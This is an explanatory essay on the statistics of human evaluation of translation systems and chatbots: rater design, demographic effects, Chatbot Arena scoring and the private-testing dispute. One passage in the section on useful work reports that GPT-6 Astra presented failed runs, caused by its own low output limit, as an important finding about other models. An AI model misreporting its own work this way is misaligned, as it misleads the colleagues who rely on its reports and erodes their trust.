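Even large evaluations can be too small when systems are close in quality. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 600 judgments per system on a scale from 0 to 100. For English-French, the evaluations could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points or more, but the median difference between systems was 1.2. They calculate that it would take at least two to three times as many judgments to increase power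 notably.

They also suggest checking the results at a few planned points and stopping early if the winner is already clear. This could save 18% of the judgments without reducing power. Researchers must fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each one. Otherwise, repeatedly checking the results and stopping at the first significant difference will produce too many false positives.

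### Who should rate which texts?

These calculations depend on assumed variances, so it helps to check the designs against real ratings. Riley and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, mostly single sentences. Seven professional translators marked errors in 15 sets of English-German translations, and six did the same for 13 sets of English-Chinese ones. Three of them rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate a smaller study by using a subset of the ratings, then simulate a repeat by using a different subset.

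Stable ranking probability measures repeatability as the share of repeat studies that preserve the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study. If the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, a repeat counts only if it also ranks A above B and C above D, though its differences don't have to be significant.

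A high probability doesn't mean the ranking is correct, because a biased design can give the same wrong ranking every time. A study too small to find any significant difference also gets a high probability automatically. This probably had little effect here, since many pairs of systems were so far apart that nearly every simulated study could distinguish them.

Giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document generally worked best. This rule roughly doubled repeatability for English-German. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, without keeping documents together, generally worked less well but was still much better than having no rule.

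When one rater scores every system's translation of a document, the document's difficulty, the rater's general severity and the rater's strictness about the subject affect all the systems, so they cancel out in the comparison. Belz and Kow's Latin square gave each rater equal numbers of texts from each system but sent different systems' versions of a text to different raters. A researcher today would probably do better to give all versions of a text to the same rater, provided that raters can read them all without tiring.

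The results were less clear on how to divide the work among raters. In theory, equal shares are best. If Ruth does 80% of the work and Nadia and Piet do 10% each, their leanings average out only as well as those of 1.5 raters with equal shares. The English-German simulations favoured equal shares, but for English-Chinese, studies were more stable when very few raters did most of the work.

Riley and colleagues explain this by how closely the translators agreed. For English-German, the correlation between two translators' rankings was 0.40 on single documents and 0.69 on all the documents they shared. For English-Chinese, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.85. The English-Chinese translators disagreed more about individual documents but agreed more about which systems were better overall, so one of them could rate most of the documents and reach much the same ranking as another would have. When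 they split the documents equally, each rated only a small share, and their judgments were noisier on so few documents.

The simulation may also have favoured unequal shares. The English-Chinese documents came in two halves, each with its own three raters. If one person rates each half, only nine studies are possible for a given set of documents, so about one in nine pairs of simulated studies would contain the same ratings. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise.

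### One rating per text, or more than ten?

The simulations also confirmed that adding texts helps more than adding ratings per text, as the formula implies. For the same total number of ratings, rating each translation once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many translations twice. Yet two other papers recommend many more ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) find that more than ten are often best. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) find that even five to ten are too few for many purposes and that as many as 100 can help.

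Pandita and colleagues studied a different kind of comparison, testing which of two models gave labels closer to people's. In their datasets, people had labelled items such as online comments as toxic or not. They fitted statistical distributions to these labels and used them to simulate new labels. Model A drew its labels from the same distributions as the people, while model B drew them from distributions mixed with random noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to identify A as the better model. The table shows the results for two definitions of "closer".

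| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

One or two ratings per item were best for the majority label, which fits the translation results. Measuring the spread of ratings takes many ratings of the same item. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, a single rating gives only a yes or a no, and even five give a poor estimate of that share.

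Homan and colleagues found a similar contrast with numerical ratings. When they measured how far each model's scores were from the average human score, extra ratings per item helped more than extra items, and 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each. When they instead counted the items on which each model was closer to that average, extra items helped more, because a small change in an item's average human score seldom changes which model is closer.

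The very high numbers of ratings per item partly reflect how the simulations worked. In the table, the best designs for measuring the spread used only six to eight items. That was enough because model B was never truly better than model A on any item, so almost any small set of items would show A ahead. Real chatbots are better on some questions and worse on others, so eight questions would be far too few to compare them.

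The simulations also treated the ratings of different items as independent, as if each item had new raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this by resampling real raters and tracking them across items. The number of ratings needed rose by up to five times. For the chatbot conversations, 40 ratings per item were now best even for matching the majority label, because people disagree a good deal about what is safe and three raters can easily produce a different majority label than forty would.

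Whether to add texts or raters depends mostly on the purpose of the comparison. To find out which chatbot is more accurate on average, the bank should use many questions, rate most of them once and spread the work over many people. If it wants to know whether an answer about debt offends some customers and reassures others, it needs many ratings of that answer. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, likewise recommend more items for measuring majority votes and more raters per item for measuring the range of opinion.

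The more subjective the task, the more raters a comparison needs, but they don't all have to rate the same answers. For example, thirty raters can each rate the answers to ten of 300 questions, with only one rating per question.

The translators in the stability study were professionals used to marking errors, and Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit less expert raters. The study had at most three ratings per translation, so Riley and colleagues could not test larger numbers, such as ten. They cite a 2015 study by Graham, Baldwin and Mathur in which crowd workers' scores for a translation became dependable only with at least 15 ratings. That study aimed to score individual translations accurately, which takes more ratings per text than ranking systems does.

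### Correcting for raters after the study

Researchers often adjust for raters' severity after collecting the ratings, usually by converting each rating to a z-score. They subtract the rater's average from the rating, then divide by the standard deviation of that rater's ratings. Every rater then has an average of 0 and the same spread, so a harsh rater or one who uses the whole scale no longer dominates the results.

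In the translation simulations, z-scores helped most when texts were poorly assigned, with one or two raters doing most of the work or different raters scoring different systems' versions of a document. In those cases they made rankings much more stable. In well-designed studies the gain was often small, so Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly. The choice can affect a published ranking, as in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), where some systems would have ranked higher on raw scores than on z-scores.

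Subtracting a rater's average can remove real differences in quality along with the rater's severity, as it did when Ruth had rated mostly A's answers. Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences when a rater's scores vary little. If Nadia gives nine answers a 5 and one a 4, her average is 4.9 and her standard deviation is 0.3, so the 4 becomes −3.0. Piet gives two answers each of the scores from 1 to 5, so his 1 becomes only −1.4. Nadia's minor criticism now counts more than twice as much as the worst score Piet could give. The risk is greatest when each person rates only a few texts.

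Z-scores also don't remove each rater's preference for particular systems, so they would not have fixed the problem in the emoji study. *ELQA* (2022) adds that z-scores don't account for which answers belong to the same question, and so don't directly show how a rater ranked those answers. Because every rater's average becomes 0, the bank could not use z-scores to check whether a chatbot meets a fixed standard.

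*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate correction, which assumes that every output has a true quality level and estimates how often each rater gives each label to outputs at each level. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and two raters, Nadia and Ruth, each mark 95% of wrong answers as wrong. Nadia also marks 5% of correct answers as wrong, while Ruth, who is stricter, marks 40% of them as wrong. If only Nadia judges an answer and marks it wrong, the chance that it is correct is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%. If only Ruth judges it and marks it wrong, the chance is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. The method gives the answer partial credit equal to this chance instead of counting it as wrong.

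Bonagiri and colleagues tested how much rankings changed when they used only some of the raters. On a set of chatbot answers where pairs of raters agreed 53% of the time, their method gave steadier rankings than a majority vote. On conversations labelled for abuse, where agreement was 84%, both methods gave the same ranking. On a small set of medical summaries with few raters, the majority vote gave slightly steadier rankings, probably because there were too few ratings to estimate each rater's habits. The method assumes that raters err independently and that each output has one true quality level. If raters differ in taste, it may treat those in the minority as unreliable and give their ratings less weight.

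## Do results hold for other people, tasks, languages and newer models?

Suppose the bank's study was large and well run, and chatbot A won. The raters were all British adults under 40, the questions were all about mortgages and in English, and the chatbots were this year's versions. A might not win if the raters were older, if the questions were about pensions or in Polish, or if it were compared with next year's chatbots. As with bias, such a change can alter the ranking only if it affects one chatbot more than the other.

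### Differences between groups and within them

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studied how raters' backgrounds affect their judgments of safety. It collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. In one part, 104 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe. In the other part, raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters for each conversation rather than the three to five used in most studies of this kind.

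Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% judged the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters, so a majority vote among the White raters would not have flagged it.

The researchers picked this conversation because it divided people so clearly, but even here most of the disagreement was between people of the same race. Suppose a pool is half White and half Black and votes at these rates. Overall, 53% say "unsafe", so the variance of a yes-or-no verdict is 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249. Each group's rate is 17 points from the overall rate, so the difference between the groups contributes 0.17², or 0.029, which is 12% of the variance. The other 88% comes from differences within the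 groups.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for all 350 conversations. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each group and a matching figure for agreement between the group's members and everyone else.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Black raters | 0.193 | 0.181 |
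| Latino raters | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| White raters | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |

Two raters of the same gender or ethnicity were hardly more likely to agree than two who differed, and women and White raters agreed slightly less among themselves than with raters outside their group. The gaps were wider for combinations of race and gender, but there were only nine White men and nine Asian women, and few of the differences in the table remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

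Studies have often disagreed about which rater traits matter, and one reason may be statistical. In the POPQUORN dataset, 262 raters each judged about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness. If one 60-year-old is harsh, an analysis that treats those 50 ratings as separate evidence about 60-year-olds will make age look important. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN and a hate speech dataset with a model that gave each rater their own level of severity. No trait had a clear overall effect in either dataset, although an earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found some. A few traits did affect how people responded to particular content. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The model shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so the result doesn't prove that the traits have no overall effect.

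Work on other kinds of labelling also finds mostly weak links between raters' politics and their labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured these links for posts about American elections, on an index from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). For ideology, they ranged from 0.06 for the label "conspiracy theory" to 0.27 for "speculation".

A rater's demographic trait can explain little of the total variation in ratings and still make a large difference for a small group. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether raters called them sexist. Yet the odds of raters from Africa calling a tweet sexist were about one-seventeenth of the comparison group's odds.

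People within a group differ so much that one member represents the rest poorly. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, estimated what share of a group would find a comment toxic. A language model's estimate of the percentage among women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts, mostly because a few yes-or-no answers give only a rough estimate of a percentage. If 70% of a group would object to an answer, a study needs to ask about 80 people from that group to estimate the share to within 10 points.

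### Whether rankings change with the audience

People who disagree about individual answers may still rank chatbots in the same order. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using 21 language models from 2023 and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, received replies from up to four models and scored each reply with a slider.

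Some models' ranks differed a lot by region. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Chance could explain part of this, because when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores varied so much that they barely separated the top ten models.

How well a model did also depended on the topic. A small open model called Zephyr did very well when participants raised controversial subjects and poorly when they could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Kirk and colleagues balanced the broad types of conversation before comparing regions, but people in different regions could still ask about different things. People who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, also preferred different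 answers, so topic doesn't fully explain differences in taste.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran a much larger study, with 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then chose a winner or declared a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

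Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so chance alone would move them a place or two. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected all three comparisons about equally, and the larger figure for age is probably real. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. They have published the data, so others can check the result.

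Age is therefore a sensible trait for the bank to check first, but people within any group will probably still disagree. In Kirk and colleagues' American sample, when the most popular model appeared with three others, it was the favourite only 45% of the time.

### Single sentences and whole documents

A ranking can also depend on how much text raters see. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their program translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. Bilingual raters had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and their scores for the program and the professionals did not differ statistically significantly.

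Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators a machine translation and a human translation and asked which better conveyed the original. When shown single sentences, the translators chose the machine translation 50% of the time and the human translation 41%, which was not a significant difference. When shown whole documents, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human translation 52%, which was a significant difference. For fluency, they preferred the human translation in both conditions.

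Some faults show up only when someone reads the whole document. A translated bank leaflet might call the same charge an "early repayment charge" in one sentence and an "exit fee" in the next. Either translation is acceptable, but a customer who reads both may think there are two charges.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports two more problems. Half the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English, and such text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. When the researchers used only sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better than the program's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap in quality between the program's translations and the human ones than other raters did. The original finding was therefore reasonable for isolated sentences, many of them translated from English, but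 the claim was about news translation in general.

The yearly translation contest began showing raters the surrounding document in 2019. In recent years, most of its raters have highlighted each error in a passage as major or minor, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. By 2025 the organisers were giving the systems whole multi-paragraph documents to translate. General-purpose language models now rank among the best systems for many languages.

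The same problem could arise with chatbots. If the bank's raters judge one reply at a time, they can't notice that a chatbot quoted one interest rate at the start of a conversation and another at the end.

### Scores from raters in different languages

Suppose chatbot A averages 4.2 with English-speaking raters and 3.7 with Polish-speaking ones. The chatbot may be worse in Polish, but the Polish raters may also be stricter, the questions may be harder, or the Polish word for "good" on the form may set a higher standard. Differences in strictness alone could easily produce this gap, given how much strictness varied even among professional translators working on the same language pair.

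Comparing one chatbot's lead over another across languages is safer than comparing raw scores, because a strict group of raters lowers both chatbots' scores. If A leads B by 0.3 in English and trails by 0.2 in Polish, the ranking seems to change with the language. The sizes of the leads are harder to compare, since one group may use the whole scale and the other only the top half.

To compare the scores themselves, the bank could have both groups rate some of the same English items. Licht and colleagues (2022), at Meta, had raters for many languages score a shared set of English sentence pairs, and adjusted each group's results accordingly. If the Polish raters scored the shared items 0.4 lower, the gap of 0.5 would shrink to 0.1. The adjustment assumes that people are as strict in English as in their own language, which may not be true. The bank could also hire bilingual raters to judge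 answers in both languages, although they may not resemble customers who speak only Polish.

The large international datasets don't settle whether results hold across countries and languages. Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers, so their results for Asia or Africa describe people there who can comfortably chat in English. Prabhakaran and colleagues also used English text, analysing how offensive 4,309 people in 21 countries found English comments. Agreement (alpha) was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.087 among people from China and culturally related countries. Agreement may be lower in the second group because its members have more varied views about offence, or because some of them missed the tone of the English.

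### From good ratings to useful work

People usually rate texts to predict how useful they will be, but researchers seldom test the prediction. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how it affects people doing a task. They cite a 2015 survey in which about 75% of published systems relied on intrinsic evaluation, and informally estimate the later share at 90% or more. One reason for this reliance is that tasks vary too much to standardise easily. Belz and Kow did compare ratings with success at finding a picture, and found that clarity ratings predicted success well but fluency ratings predicted it poorly.

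Models can also rank very differently on human preferences and technical tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in Petrova and colleagues' study but 13th on HELM, a set of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Neither ranking measures how often people could use its answers successfully.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, came closer to measuring usefulness by giving models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Each task had a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score was the share it met. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They were also close on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, with scores of 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra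 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The next versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch, and none of the six met the employee standard.

This is good evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks and still produce work that a particular employer would not accept. Such tests are less reliable for deciding which of two models does the work better. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 9 points, so two equally good models could easily end up 10 points apart.

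Results also depend on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. An employer choosing between models should test them on its own work.

Grading finished work can also reveal mistakes that a quick reading would miss. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague who relied on the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, though someone rating it for clarity might have been impressed.

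### When every system scores well

A method that easily separated the systems of 2019 may not separate current ones. As Gehrmann and colleagues observed, surface features such as fluency often don't distinguish newer systems. If nearly every answer deserves the top score, the ratings can't show which system is better. Smaller differences also take more judgments to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. If the best system's lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1, a study needs 16 times as many judgments to detect it with the same certainty.

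Easy prompts make this worse. A language model judged that 92.6% of the conversations in Petrova and colleagues' study had achieved the participant's purpose, so few could show which chatbot was more capable. Ties also depended on the criterion. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner and in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Both chatbots may have been safe, or an ordinary chat about sport or cooking may have given neither a chance to do harm. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities in conversations designed to bring them out. The DICES conversations did this by provoking the chatbot, and a third of the verdicts were "unsafe".

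Organisers can also make the test harder. For the 2025 translation contest, they chose source texts that would be hard for programs to translate. Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, and had already dropped a simple chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. This keeps the test informative, but models then fail every remaining task partly because of how the tasks were selected, so an average over those tasks will understate how much of the job models can do.

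Hard prompts can also make a comparison unfair. If the bank compares chatbots A and B on questions that A got wrong last month, A starts at a disadvantage. The bank should choose difficult questions without looking at either chatbot's answers, for example by asking advisers which ones new staff struggle with.

Replacing prompts also makes it hard to measure progress, since a lower score may come from harder prompts or a worse chatbot. The bank could keep some prompts the same every year and have raters score last year's answers again, mixed in with the new ones. If the old answers score 0.3 lower than they did a year ago, the raters have probably become stricter, and the bank should allow for that before concluding that the chatbot has got worse.

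### Choosing raters and prompts for a stated population

A study's result is easier to apply if the researchers decide in advance which people, tasks and models it should describe. For example, a bank testing its chatbot might specify British customers aged 18 or over, the questions they sent in the past six months, and the chatbot versions available in November. It can then draw its raters and questions from those populations.

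Suppose half its customers are 55 or over. The bank recruits 300 raters online, and only 30 of them are that old. Younger raters prefer A by 0.4 points, while older ones prefer B by 0.2. The plain average puts A ahead by 0.34, because 90% of the raters are young. Weighting the age groups by their share of customers gives the right figure for this case:

A's lead among customers = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.1

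Petrova and colleagues corrected their rankings in a similar way, using census figures for age, ethnicity and politics. Weighting makes the result less precise, though. Here, half the result depends on 30 people. If opinions vary as much within one age group as within the other, the 300 raters give only as much precision as 108 would in a sample with the right proportions. Recruiting 150 people from each age group would avoid this loss.

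Neither method corrects for traits that the researchers did not consider. People over 55 who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with computers than most customers of that age, and may find a confusing answer easier to follow. The bank could check for this by inviting some randomly chosen customers to a branch and comparing their ratings with those of the online group.

Evaluators should choose questions with the same care. Petrova and colleagues let participants talk about whatever they liked, and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, while only 2.4% were for technical help. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is best at helping someone fix a computer. The bank can draw a random sample of its customers' real questions, after removing personal details. It should add extra questions about rare but serious matters, such as missed mortgage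 payments, and give each less weight in the average so that these matters count in proportion to how often they occur.

The bank should also report A's lead separately for each age group and each type of question, with a margin of error for each. In the example, a reader who saw only the overall lead of 0.1 might conclude that the choice hardly matters, even though A serves younger customers better and B serves older ones better.

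## What do public votes on chatbots measure?

The bank could look up both chatbots in a public ranking instead of running its own study. The best known is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena. A visitor to the website types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed systems side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site reveals the systems' names only after the vote.

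Chatbot Arena hides the models' identities from its voters. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people in the site's first nine months. Voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted. But the site doesn't train them or give them a criterion, so one may vote for the more accurate answer and another for the more entertaining one.

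### From votes to scores

Ranking systems by their share of wins would be unfair, because some systems face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a single score and assumes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between the two systems' scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

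Here d is A's score minus B's. Only differences matter, so adding 100 points to every score would change nothing.

| A's lead in points | Share of votes A should win | Votes between A and B needed to exclude a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,150 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 185 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

The last column is the number of votes at which a 95% confidence interval for A's share excludes 50%, if the votes split exactly as expected. For a 20-point lead, A's expected share is 2.9 percentage points above a tie. With n votes, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.5/√n, so 1.96 standard errors fall below 2.9 percentage points when n reaches about 1,150. Real votes rarely split exactly as expected, so even with a true 20-point lead, the interval from 1,150 votes would still include 50% about half the time. Detecting the lead 80%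 of the time takes about 2,400 votes.

The model can compare two systems even if no one has voted between them. If A wins 64% of its votes against a third system, C, and B wins 53% against C, then A is 100 points above C and B is 20 points above C. A should therefore lead B by 80 points and win 61% of the votes between them. Because Arena's scores use this indirect evidence, Arena can often distinguish two systems with fewer direct votes than the table shows.

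The calculation assumes that one number can describe a system's strength. If A is better than B at writing code and worse at writing letters, the gap between their scores depends on how many visitors ask for code.

### Do voters notice what careful readers notice?

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same answer pairs. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, and the other from one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, looking up facts. They agreed with the voters on 73% to 83% of pairs, and with each other on 79% of pairs for one weaker model and 90% for the other. The researchers think the students agreed less with the voters than with each other mainly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

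These figures are less reassuring than they look because GPT-4 Turbo usually won. Voters preferred it 76% to 81% of the time, and the students preferred it 83% to 89% of the time. Two people who picked it at random at those rates would agree on roughly 67% to 75% of pairs, if ties were rare. The check shows that voters can tell a strong model from a weak one, which is easier than choosing between the closely matched systems at the top of the ranking.

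### Adjusting for style

Voters may also reward long or neatly formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena tries to correct for this. They added covariates to the Bradley-Terry model, which are extra variables whose effects the model estimates along with the systems' scores. The covariates are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

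log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + length effect × length difference + formatting effects

The adjustment for length divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. If A writes 600 words and B writes 400, the length difference is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the model estimates a length effect of 0.5, length adds 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2) to A's log-odds of winning. That is about 17 points on Arena's scale, so a raw lead of 20 points would shrink to 3.

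When Arena introduced the adjustment, two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude tied for first on difficult prompts. Length had a much larger effect than any kind of formatting.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because longer answers often contain more useful content. A chatbot that shows each step of a repayment calculation writes longer answers, and customers may prefer them because they can check the sums. The votes show only that longer answers tend to win, so the adjustment removes credit for the explanation as well as for any padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the two would require randomised trials. Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment with padded answers gives some reason to think that content matters more.

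The adjustment can also remove too little, since it covers only the features that someone thought to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later experiment with adding emojis and emotional tone. The effects of style also vary with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena found in August 2025 that they differed for answers based on web searches, and returned to unadjusted scores for that ranking while it studied the difference.

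If a chatbot leads the rankings both before and after the adjustment, length and formatting probably don't explain its lead. If it leads only before the adjustment, it's impossible to tell from the votes whether visitors liked the padding or the extra information.

### Careless votes and fragile first places

Some visitors probably vote without reading the answers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested how much this could matter by replacing some of 55,000 published Arena votes with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three test models rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

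Random votes pull every model's share of wins towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between scores but should mostly preserve their order. The changes in rank therefore look like noise among models with similar scores and few votes. The model that rose five places had fallen two places when 5% of the votes were random, which also points to noise. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so a model that appeared in more votes would probably move less. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

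Careless votes are hard to identify because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across five criteria and four pairs of models. The researchers suggest checking whether a person's votes as a whole produce an odd ranking of the systems, rather than looking for unusual single votes, since people tend to agree more about systems than about single answers. In September 2025 Arena began removing the votes of people whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal. Researchers have also shown in simulations that deliberate manipulation could change the ranking.

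Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which system ranked first. Their method estimates how strongly each vote affects the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores. They applied it to several rankings of AI models and, for comparison, to basketball results.

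| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Search Arena, human votes | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench, automatic judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

The top two systems in the Chatbot Arena data were versions of GPT-4. In each of the two decisive votes, one of them lost to a system ranked 43rd or lower. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a loss is very unlikely, so it lowers a system's score more than a loss to a close rival would.

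This is a worst-case test, and losing two votes at random would almost never have changed the winner. The result shows that the two versions were practically tied, so first place meant very little. Arena publishes confidence intervals, which should help readers spot such ties. But Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which one system was the clear leader according to its interval until they removed a small fraction of the votes.

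Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's ranking was more robust because of its 80 carefully written questions and its expert raters. The expert raters can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking was almost as robust with an automatic judge. MT-bench also compared only six models, and a large gap between the top two would make any ranking hard to overturn.

### The dispute over private testing

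A more serious criticism is that Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names, before any score becomes public, and then decide which one to release. In data collected from January to March 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including a separate ranking for image tasks. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

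Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena has since become a business that sells evaluations to AI developers. Its annualised revenue was $100 million in June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

Testing many versions of a model can raise the best score through luck alone. If a company submitted 27 identical copies of one model and each got 1,000 votes, the standard error of each score would be about 11 points. The highest score would on average be about 22 points (two standard errors) too high. If the company could publish that score and withdraw the other 26, its model would look better than it is.

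Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

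Arena's better argument is that the benefit is small. It simulated identical submissions using its own voting data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure: with 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 copies would score about 14 points too high. The gain also fades as new visitors vote, because it came from chance. If Arena pooled the old votes with 3,000 new ones, an 11-point excess would shrink to about 5 or 6.

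Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from their own simulation, in which the versions differed in true strength. One part of the paper gave a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, and another gave about 100 points for ten. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation in strength the researchers had chosen. It added in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping a developer find a better version is part of a benchmark's job. The objection to the numbers is sound, and neither 50 nor 100 points is a good estimate of what companies gained.

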